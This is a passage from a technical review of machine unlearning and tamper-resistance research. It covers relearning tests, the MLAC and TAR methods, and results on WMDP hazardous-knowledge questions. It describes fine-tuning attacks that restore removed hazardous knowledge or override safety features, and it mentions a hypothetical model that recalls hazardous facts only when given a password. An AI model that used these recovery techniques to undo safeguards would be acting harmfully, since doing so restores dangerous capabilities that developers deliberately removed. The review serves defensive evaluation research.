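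An attack that is too short makes some directions look safer than they are. In the example with curvatures 9 and 0.1, ten steps leave 90% of a shift in the flat direction, and a defender using the exact hypergradient would put nearly all the change there. After 500 steps, only 0.7% of that shift remains. Most of a shift survives only if the curvature is small compared with $1/(\eta T)$, which is 1 for the ten-step attack and 0.02 for the 500-step attack.

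If the defender simulates the wrong attacker, the exact hypergradient can be worse than the first-order approximation. Suppose the real attacker uses different data, which swaps the curvatures to 0.1 along the first weight and 9 along the second. If the outer gradient is still $(1, 1)$, the correct hypergradient is about $(0.904, 10^{-10})$. The exact hypergradient for the simulated attacker is nearly perpendicular to this, so the defender's update achieves almost nothing against the real attacker. The first-order update has a cosine of 0.71 with the correct direction for either attacker. A defender who simulated both attackers and averaged the exact hypergradients would get about $(0.45, 0.45)$, the same direction as the first-order update.

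## How relearning tests measure whether knowledge was removed

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model and then measures its score on material it should no longer know. If the score recovers, either the knowledge was still in the weights or the fine-tuning taught it again. How well a test distinguishes these cases depends mostly on the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | What a recovered score suggests | Main doubt |
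|---|---|---|
| Part of the forget set | The knowledge is cheap to get back | The model may have learned the answers from these data |
| Public text on a related topic | Knowledge can return without access to the forget set | The text may contain hints |
| The retain set alone | The forget set still influences the weights | The model may generalise from similar examples |
| Facts that don't overlap with the tested ones | The tested facts were hidden, not removed | The facts may not be fully independent |

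### The never-trained comparison

Since even a model retrained without the forget set can learn the material from the fine-tuning data, a tester can give such a model the same fine-tuning and compare the results. Let $\theta_u$ be the unlearned weights, $\theta_r$ the retrained ones, and $A(\theta)$ the weights that fine-tuning produces from $\theta$. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy on forget-set examples left out of the fine-tuning, the useful quantity is the gap

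$$G = \mathrm{Acc}\big(A(\theta_u)\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(A(\theta_r)\big).$$

Suppose an unlearned model rises from 50% to 70%. If the retrained model does the same, $G$ is zero and the increase is ordinary learning. If the retrained model stays at 50%, the extra 20 points come from something left in the unlearned weights.

Retraining gives a different model each time, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses a population of independently retrained models as the standard. In many cases, the unlearned models' internal representations differed more from those of the retrained models than the retrained models' representations differed from each other, and relearning attacks could exploit what remained.

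### Fine-tuning image classifiers on the retain set

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, then applied a dozen unlearning methods to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. Next they fine-tuned each model for ten passes through the retain set, adding 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures, and measured accuracy on forgotten pictures left out of the fine-tuning.

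A classifier recognises an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane whether or not that photograph was in its training data. The retrained model was therefore already near 100% accuracy on typical or randomly chosen forget sets, which left nothing to detect. Siddiqui and colleagues concentrated instead on atypical pictures, which a network tends to get right only if it trained on them. The retrained model scored just under 50% on these.

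Several methods came close to that figure straight after unlearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised some of them from around 50% to nearly 100%. These included SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones, and Circuit Breakers, which does the same to its internal representations. The retrained model's score did not change, since it had already trained on the retain set and had little left to learn from it, so $G$ was about 50 points. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten pictures, so it could not have supplied the answers.

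The pattern held when the 500 pictures came from all ten classes, on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, and with a network about twice the size. It was weaker on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs. There, SCRUB was already 18 points above the retrained model after unlearning, and retain-only fine-tuning widened the gap to 30 points (93.4% against 63.5%). Recovery was also weaker when unseen test images replaced the retain set, especially with few or no forgotten pictures included, so further training on the original data seems to contribute to recovery by itself.

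Membership inference, a common privacy check, would not have detected any of this. It is used to distinguish a model's training examples from unseen ones, and 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Siddiqui and colleagues measured 51.6% for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, although they used a simple version of the attack and a stronger one might do better.

This is the cleanest evidence that unlearning can leave the forget set's influence in place, but it concerns individual pictures in networks of 11 to 21 million weights, not a body of knowledge spread over many documents. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that resistance to relearning correlated with how far unlearning had moved the weights, and they built new methods on that observation.

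### Facts that cannot help one another

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to run the test on language models without retraining them. They unlearn a collection of facts, fine-tune on some of them and test on the rest. The facts must be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the others. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help you work out when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. If fine-tuning on the first fact brings back the second, the model must still have had the second after unlearning.

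This works because unlearning usually covers both groups of facts at once. If unlearning has only made the model less likely to produce the facts, fine-tuning on one group can reverse that general tendency and bring back the other group too. If unlearning has removed the facts, the model may answer more often after fine-tuning, but its answers about the other group will still be guesses.

Deeb and Roger state the goal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

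$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0.$$

In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. The definition applies only to answers that can't be inferred from general knowledge, such as which of two neighbouring years is correct.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. WMDP needed heavy pruning because many of its questions repeat each other or draw on the same information. Of 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, 785 survived. For each set, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157. They tried gradient difference, training on random incorrect answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations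 on hazardous text. They report the recovery rate,

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}\big(A(\theta_u)\big)}{\mathrm{Acc}\big(A(\theta_o)\big)},$$

where $\theta_o$ is the original model. For facts from the original training, $R$ was at least 88% for every method that kept the loss in retain accuracy to 5% or less. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. With RMU at a strength that cut retain accuracy to 25%, fine-tuning still restored much of the accuracy on event dates.

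The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so it overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the recovery rate to 83%. A model that guessed every answer would have an uncorrected recovery rate of about 31%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion for facts from the original training, but it matters when the rate is low.

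For a fourth dataset, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and taught them to Llama by fine-tuning. The original Llama, which had never learned these birthdays, reached at most 31.2% accuracy on some of them after fine-tuning on the others. This confirms that learning some birthdays barely helps the model with the rest. To check that the test finds knowledge known to be present, they stored birthdays by training only the first half of the layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

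Ordinary unlearning gave a different result on the birthdays than on the other datasets. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, close to chance. The first version of the experiment had shown recovery there too, but some names in it appeared twice with different birthdays, and the result changed once Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates. Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that tests on facts taught by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. His evidence comes from one dataset, but the concern applies to TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions about invented authors, because it relies on such facts.

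A low score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high score is that it remained. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts would not recover the rest. Roger's post describes a worse case, a model that resists fine-tuning and recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. This model would score low on the test even though it still contained the facts. This limitation is serious for methods that train against a simulated attacker, because they aim to make fine-tuning fail. When such a method passes, the attacks tried did not recover the knowledge, but the weights may still contain it.

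### Part of the forget set and related text

An attacker might have a few of the forgotten documents or only public text on the same subject. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested both situations and call the result benign relearning, because the fine-tuning data do not contain the answers. In one experiment, they unlearned material about Harry Potter, then fine-tuned the model on excerpts without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model started to produce the name again. A similar test on TOFU recovered book titles that were missing from the fine-tuning data. On both datasets, the success rate exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell as unlearning went deeper.

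Relearning also restored memorised text. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite passages, then unlearned the excerpt. For relearning, they used general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. They gave the model the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and scored its continuation with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the true text from 0 to 1. The score before unlearning was 0.84.

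| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| KL minimisation | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 0.44 |

A list of character facts can't teach a model the wording of a novel, so the recovered text must have come from the weights. The result for hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average score fell from 5.92 to 1.27 after gradient ascent, then rose to 6.2 after fine-tuning on general public articles. A score above the original suggests that fine-tuning did more than restore lost knowledge. It may have changed how readily the model answers, or taught it something that helps it answer the questions. Fine-tuning a model never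 trained on the hazardous knowledge on the same articles would have settled this.

Fine-tuning can bring back unlearned knowledge that is absent from the fine-tuning data. In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then fine-tuned the model on portions that stopped at "Anthony". With seven repetitions of the pair in the original data, the longest fine-tuning brought "Mark" back in 100% of trials. The rate fell to 23% with three repetitions and to zero with one. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name without breaking the link between them, so restoring "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

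### Similar topic or similar syntax

Hu and colleagues attributed benign relearning to fine-tuning text that is related to the forgotten topic. A later benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this, since models recovered the most when fine-tuned on the text closest to that topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the comparison. BLUR trained models for one pass through each dataset, and because the datasets differed in size, some models received more updates than others. When models were trained for the same number of steps and each was scored at its best step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text on the right topic.

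They then tested the effects of topic and syntax separately on TOFU. The model had to forget the full names of ten invented authors. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions with the same wording as the forgotten ones, but about different authors' full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, however long it ran, while fine-tuning on the second recovered them within a few updates.

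Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this by looking at which words unlearning suppresses. The answers in TOFU follow a template, roughly "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. As unlearning proceeded, the loss on the template grew faster than the loss on the name, so the model was mostly forgetting how to begin the sentence. Fine-tuning on other authors restored the beginning, and the model then produced the name again. When they paraphrased the forget set in varied forms before unlearning, the two losses stayed close together, and after 50 unlearning steps fine-tuning no longer recovered the names.

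The evidence for syntax is good but not conclusive. The same-form questions came from the retain set, whereas the questions about the same authors came from the forget set and had been through unlearning, so the two sets differed in more than wording. The measure of syntactic similarity is also crude, because it counts single-character edits. Still, Hu and colleagues' name experiment fits the syntactic account fairly well. English text ending in "Anthony" brought "Mark" back every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9% of trials, no more often than gibberish did. Lists of women's names, which had the right format but the wrong content, brought it back in 20% of trials.

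Failure to recover knowledge is therefore weak evidence of removal if the fine-tuning text covers the right topic but has the wrong form. Deeb and Roger's design avoids this problem because it uses the same question format for fine-tuning and testing.

### Eight methods under the same tests

Papers use different models and attacks, which makes their scores hard to compare. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models against the same eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call tampering, changed the model's weights or internal activations. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, for the best version of each method. The last column shows conversational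 quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | After unlearning | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
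| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Representation rerouting, the language-model form of Circuit Breakers, does very well in the first two columns of figures but loses nearly all of its gains in the third. Every model that was still usable after unlearning regained more than 30 points. TAR, the simulated-attacker method of Tamirisa and colleagues, resisted relearning best, but its model often had trouble producing fluent text.

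Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, some of them from the forget set, and did not compare the results with a model that had never been trained on the material. Their design therefore can't rule out new learning, but accuracy recovered so quickly that this explanation is unlikely. No fine-tuning run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

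### Budget, settings and seeds

A relearning score depends on how the tester fine-tunes the model as well as on the model itself. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths on a model protected by RepNoise, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. The defence seemed to work at some settings, but at the most effective ones the model did as well as an unprotected model given the same fine-tuning. A tester who tried only one learning rate could have reported either result.

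Longer fine-tuning does not always recover more knowledge. On TOFU, Hu and colleagues found that success fell after about 40 steps, so a tester who measures only at the end can miss the peak. Each optimiser also needs its own search for a learning rate. Deeb and Roger used Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and uses the gradients only to set the direction, so a rate that suits Lion may be wrong for Adam.

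Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, studied whether models keep refusing harmful requests after an attack. This safeguard differs from unlearning, but testing it raises the same measurement problem. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pair of model and attack. They counted a trial only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general benchmark, because some attacks produced models that complied with everything but could no longer give useful help. They also cite a review which found that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers found that the best defences resisted several hundred.

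Searching widely introduces a bias, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. This probably explains some of the gap between the birthday control's 31.2% and the 25% expected from guessing. The remedy is to run the same search on the never-trained model as on the unlearned one, so that the bias affects both.

A difference of a few points between two defences, each tested with one seed, is also weak evidence that one is better, because results vary randomly between runs. Deeb and Roger averaged two runs with different test questions and calculated a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points, which accounts for the choice of questions but not the randomness of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that harmfulness scores changed, often substantially, with the random seed, the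 number of passes through the data and the dataset.

### Endpoint scores and area scores

Most tests record the score before and after fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object that this treats a model that fails at step 50 the same as one that holds out for 400 steps. Their tamper resistance integral adds up the model's performance over the whole attack:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t) \cdot \mathrm{Capability}(t)\, dt.$$

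Safety is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions after $t$ steps, and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The score multiplies the two at each step, so a model cannot score well by being safe at one step and capable at another. The published scores are below 1, which implies division by the number of steps $T$.

Suppose capability stays at 0.6 and safety drops from 0.7 to 0.3 at some point in a 500-step attack. The endpoint score is 0.18 no matter when the drop happens. The area score is 0.20 if it happens at step 50 and 0.37 if it happens at step 400.

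Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four fine-tuning datasets. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, scored highest at 0.358, and TAR scored lowest at 0.145 because its capability was so low. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and a Llama 3 8B defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321. In a separate check, halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, about four times the difference between those two models, so the test does not show that the defence helped.

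The ranking also reflects how much biology each model knew before unlearning, since a model that never learned the subject gets many questions wrong and counts as safe. A high area score is evidence that unlearning removed knowledge only if the tester compares it with the score of the same model before unlearning or of a model never trained on biology.

The area under the relearning curve depends on how often the model is evaluated. Dahlgren and Muhamed evaluated their models every 100 steps, while Che and colleagues saw most of the lost accuracy return within 16 steps. Evaluating every 100 steps can't distinguish a model that fails after one step from one that fails after 99. An attacker can also stop at whichever step works best, so the highest score reached during fine-tuning is a better measure of whether the knowledge is recoverable, and the area is a better measure of how long recovery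 takes.

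## MLAC (2022): training a BERT-style model to resist fine-tuning

Most later defences that simulate an attacker build on meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), which Henderson and colleagues introduced in a 2022 workshop paper as a way to train what they called self-destructing models. They took a tiny version of BERT, a language model used mostly to classify text, and tried to stop it from learning to identify a person's gender from a biography. "Self-destructing" means that fine-tuning the model on this task should work no better than fine-tuning an untrained network, not that the model breaks when someone attacks it.

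### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues call the general goal task blocking. The defender trains a model so that adapting it to a harmful task takes an attacker as much data or computation as starting from scratch, while the model stays good at the tasks its developer wants.

The data cost matters when labelled examples are scarce. Let $M$ be accuracy on the harmful task, $D_n$ the attacker's $n$ examples, $F$ the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can afford to try, and $\theta_r$ a set of random starting weights. The advantage that the released weights $\theta$ give the attacker is

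$$E^n_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big).$$

The paper writes minima here, but a higher $M$ is better, so the attacker must be maximising. If training on 50 examples brings the released model to 75% accuracy and a random network to 60%, the advantage is 15 points. Task blocking succeeds if the advantage, averaged over several values of $n$, is zero or less.

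When data are plentiful, even a random network may learn the task eventually, and pretraining mainly saves the attacker computation. The saving at a target performance $p$ is

$$E^p_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(F, \theta_r, p) - C(F, \theta, p),$$

where $C$ is the computation the attacker spends before finding a model that reaches $p$, including any search over settings. The experiments cover only the data cost.

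A random network is a stricter standard than the retrained model used for unlearning. A BERT model that was never trained on gender labels still has an advantage from pretraining on English, and task blocking requires the defender to remove that advantage too. MLAC therefore obstructs the learning of a new task, whereas later work on hazardous knowledge tries to prevent relearning.

### The training procedure

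The model has a feature extractor with weights $\theta$, which turns a biography into a list of numbers, and small output layers called heads, which turn those numbers into predictions. One head predicts profession, the desired task. Another predicts gender and belongs to the simulated attacker. Each outer step of MLAC runs as follows:

1. Copy the extractor and the gender head, and fine-tune both on gender labels for $K$ steps.
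2. Measure the gender loss after each of these steps, on a separate batch of biographies.
3. Measure the profession loss of the original model.
4. Update the extractor to lower the profession loss and raise the average gender loss.
5. Update the gender head's starting weights and the attacker's learning rate to lower the average gender loss, and update the profession head to lower the profession loss.

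With $\phi_k$ for the attacked weights after $k$ steps, $\ell_h$ for the gender loss and $\ell_d$ for the profession loss, the extractor's objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_h(\phi_k).$$

The defender discards the fine-tuned copy after every outer step but keeps the learned starting head and learning rate, so the simulated attacker improves during training. A real attacker would normally start with an untrained head and search for a learning rate. Sixteen simulated steps may therefore achieve as much as a considerably longer real attack.

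When there are only two labels, a model can reach a very high gender loss by confidently picking the wrong one every time, but an attacker can then recover the right answers by swapping the labels. To guard against this, MLAC calibrates the copy's outputs before measuring the gender loss. It fits a linear correction with entries between −1 and 1 that makes the loss as low as possible. Suppose the copy always gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 2.30, but reversing the outputs lowers it to 0.11. The calibrated loss can't exceed 0.69, the loss of an even guess, because a correction of all zeros always produces an even guess. Calibration therefore also gives the defender's objective a lower limit, which a plain negated loss lacks.

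Danskin's theorem applies to calibration, though not to the attack as a whole. The correction minimises exactly the loss that the defender wants to raise, on the same batch and over a fixed, bounded set. The defender could therefore treat the fitted correction as a constant and still get the exact gradient. Henderson and colleagues instead solved for it with differentiable convex optimisation, which lets the gradient pass through the solution.

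### Exact gradients through sixteen steps

MLAC almost certainly uses the exact hypergradient, though Henderson and colleagues don't say so. Their algorithm differentiates the losses after the attack with respect to the starting weights, and no step truncates the gradient or replaces the attack Jacobian with the identity. They also built it on the software library `higher`. *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) explains that this library stores the inner loop's intermediate weights and computes exact gradients from them, for Adam as well as for plain gradient descent. The learned learning rate is weaker evidence. Learning it requires a gradient through the attacker's updates, but a defender could approximate that gradient without Hessians by treating the attacker's gradients as constants.

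The deepest inner loop in the experiments had 16 steps, and the example training command that Henderson and colleagues published with their code uses the same setting. This depth was typical for exact gradients at the time. Grefenstette and colleagues used 15 inner steps in one of their experiments and five in another. Memory is manageable for BERT-tiny, which has about 4.4 million weights, so 16 copies take less than 300 megabytes. For a model with 8 billion weights, 16 copies at the same precision would take about 500 gigabytes, not counting the activations that the backward pass also needs.

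Because MLAC averages the gender loss over the whole attack, its hypergradient differs from one that measures the loss only at the end. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and with the extractor and head treated as one set of weights, the part that comes from the attack is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{k-1})\,\nabla \ell_h(\phi_k).$$

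The early terms contain only a few factors, so they shrink much less than the last one. If each attack step reduces a shift in some direction to a tenth of its size, the last product after 16 steps is $10^{-16}$, but the average of all 16 products is about 0.007. The averaged hypergradient therefore doesn't vanish in directions that the attacker resets, but about 90% of that average comes from the attacker's first step. A defender can lower such an objective by making the first few steps go badly, and Tamirisa and colleagues later saw this in a large language model trained with a negated loss.

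### The biography experiment

Henderson and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each subject's gender and profession. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because the harmful task, identifying gender, was too easy on the original text. An untrained network could do it with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples, so pretraining gave an attacker little advantage for MLAC to block.

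They trained MLAC for 50,000 outer steps and then attacked the resulting model with 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies. For each attack, an automated search tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers. They repeated the search six times with different seeds and data samples. The search chose the best settings using the same biographies as the final score, which favours the attacker.

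With 16 inner steps, the blocked model learned gender identification about as poorly as a randomly initialised network at every amount of data. The real attackers trained for up to 1,000 steps, more than sixty times as long as the simulated one. Henderson and colleagues compared inner loops of 0, 4 and 16 steps and found that the number of steps was vital. Calibration helped only modestly on average.

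The most informative baseline is adversarial censoring, an older method that trains a gender head on the extractor's output and trains the extractor to make that head fail. It is equivalent to MLAC with no inner steps and no calibration, and it had no apparent effect on accuracy after fine-tuning. Adversarial censoring makes a gender head fail only at the extractor's current weights, which the attacker then changes. The comparison also rules out the simple explanation that MLAC succeeds because long training on professions alone makes a model bad at learning gender.

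The blocked model kept its performance on the desired task, classifying professions. It did better than a BERT-tiny model fine-tuned on a few examples, but the comparison is uneven because the blocked model had trained on professions throughout MLAC. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the result is expected.

### One small model and one task

The experiment is good evidence that simulating fine-tuning can help, but it provides almost no evidence about how accurate the hypergradient has to be. Setting the inner loop to zero steps removes both the simulated attack and the attack Jacobian. Separating their effects would require training with 16 inner steps twice, once with the exact hypergradient and once with the first-order approximation, and the paper doesn't include this comparison. In ordinary meta-learning, most of the benefit came from measuring the gradient after the inner steps,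 and the same could be true of MLAC.

MLAC may also have damaged the model's general grasp of English along with its ability to learn gender, because the profession loss protects only what the model needs for classifying professions. Such a model would perform like a random network on many other tasks too, including harmless ones. Fine-tuning on a third, unrelated task would have tested this, but Henderson and colleagues did not examine whether a blocked model remains easy to fine-tune, leaving that for future work. A perfect block may not be possible with this pair of tasks, because some professions are mostly male or mostly female, and accurate predictions of profession therefore necessarily contain some information about gender.

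The confidence intervals reflect differences between attackers, who had different seeds and samples, not between separate runs of MLAC. All the attackers also drew their examples from the same dataset as the defender. Henderson and colleagues list several tests they did not run, including attacks that train small added components (adapters or prefixes) instead of the model's own weights, attacks with related but different datasets, and larger models. They also did not try attackers with more than 200 examples, for whom computation might be the main burden.

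Large language models present a different problem, because they often have the harmful ability before the attack begins. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes a separate study in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing $0.20, overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The attack used half as many examples as the smallest dataset in the biography experiment, and it only had to bring out abilities the model already had. The same article calls research on self-destructing models "extremely nascent".

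### From BERT to Llama

Later methods kept MLAC's simulated attacker and its second loss for preserving useful abilities, but most changed the gradient or the outer loss. Tamirisa and colleagues switched to the first-order approximation and an outer loss different from the attacker's. Sondej and colleagues, who cite MLAC as a predecessor, train a single attacker alongside the model instead of running a separate inner loop for every update. SOPHON extended the approach to image classifiers and image-generating diffusion models, and SEAM applied the idea of self-destruction to large language models.

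As a baseline for their own method, Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, which has roughly 1,800 times as many weights as BERT-tiny. Negating the prediction loss made training diverge at various settings. They fixed this by capping the loss at the value for a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, much as calibration caps it at an even guess between two labels. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, and on general-knowledge questions outside each hazardous domain. The last column gives the average over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

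| Domain | General accuracy, original model | General accuracy, adapted MLAC | WMDP, original model | WMDP, adapted MLAC | WMDP, adapted MLAC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 49.1% | 70.5% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 26.6% | 35.1% |

Fine-tuning restored about half of the lost accuracy in biology but only a fifth in chemistry. Making the model resistant also lowered its general accuracy by between 18 and 32 points. These results are a better test of MLAC's loss than of its gradient, because Tamirisa and colleagues don't specify whether the adapted version differentiates through the attack or uses the first-order approximation.

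## TAR (2024): first-order training against many fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) applied training against a simulated attacker to a large language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tamirisa and colleagues released it in August 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR 2025. TAR keeps MLAC's inner and outer loops, but it uses the first-order approximation, trains against several kinds of attacker and measures a different loss at the attacked weights. In the published tests, fine-tuning restored far less of the hazardous knowledge after TAR than after ordinary unlearning. Other researchers later recovered most of that knowledge, and the approximate gradient is one possible reason.

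### Initial safeguard and simulated attackers

TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, which doesn't need to resist fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues designed random mapping, which assigns every token (a word or part of a word) fixed random vectors and trains the model to match its internal activations on forget-set text to those vectors. A prediction loss on retain-set text protects the model's other abilities. Random mapping alone lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning raised it to 61.6% on average.

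The second stage trains the model against simulated attackers for 750 outer steps. For biology, it uses six attackers, one for each combination of three text sources and two learning rates. Two of the sources are collections of biology text. With the third, the attacker starts on retain-set text and switches to the forget set at a random point. Every attacker updates all the model's weights for 64 steps with AdamW. Tamirisa and colleagues set aside a fifth of the forget data to measure the outer loss, because Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works worse without separate data for this.

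TAR's resistance depended heavily on which attackers were included in training. Without the attacker that switches between texts, 500-step attacks that also combined the two texts brought biology accuracy to 58.7%. Adding that 64-step attacker to training cut this to 29.7% and lowered the average over all 26 test attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that defenders can patch specific weaknesses. The result also suggests that resistance to one kind of attack only partly carries over to others.

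### The straight-through estimator

Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacker's weights after $t$ steps as the starting weights plus the total movement so far, $\phi_t = \theta + \Delta_t(\theta)$, and treat $\Delta_t$ as a constant when differentiating. They also describe this first-order approximation as a straight-through estimator, a technique from neural networks with units that switch on or off. The true derivative of such a unit is zero almost everywhere, so no training signal could pass through it, and the estimator substitutes the derivative of the identity function. The derivative of a fine-tuning attack, by contrast, contains useful information, which TAR gives up to save computation.

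Tamirisa and colleagues say they used a first-order approximation because differentiating through the attack may not be feasible. Storing the weights from all 64 steps would take about 2,000 gigabytes, and their eight GPUs had a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. Even with the first-order version, they had to move the outer optimiser's data off the GPUs during each simulated attack to free memory.

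TAR measures the outer loss at intervals along the attack instead of only at the end. The appendix gives every fourth step as an example, which yields 16 gradients from one 64-step attack, all measured on the same held-out batch. The defender in effect samples 16 attacks of different lengths for the price of one, although they are not independent. If $S$ is the set of sampled steps and $\beta$ the outer learning rate, the update is

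$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\left(\lambda_{\text{out}}\, \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi_t) + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\, \nabla L_{\text{ret}}(\theta)\right),$$

except that TAR passes the sum in brackets to a variant of AdamW instead of taking a plain gradient step. In biology, $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ is 4 and $\lambda_{\text{ret}}$ is 1.

The retain loss has two parts. For retain-set text $x$,

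$$L_{\text{ret}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta; x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $h$ stands for the model's hidden states (its internal activations), and $\theta_0$ for the weights after random mapping. The first part protects what the model outputs, and the second keeps its hidden states close to what they were before this stage. Both apply to the released weights, so their gradient is exact. Each TAR update therefore balances an exact gradient for usefulness against an approximate one for resistance.

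### Entropy or cross-entropy as the outer loss

MLAC negates the attacker's loss to get its outer loss. For a language model, the attacker's loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability $p$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v.$$

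Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy can't exceed $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, the value for a model that gives every token the same probability.

Tamirisa and colleagues compared the two outer losses over 750 outer steps, capping cross-entropy as in their adapted version of MLAC. With capped cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose only at the very start of the simulated attack, then quickly fell again. With entropy, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps.

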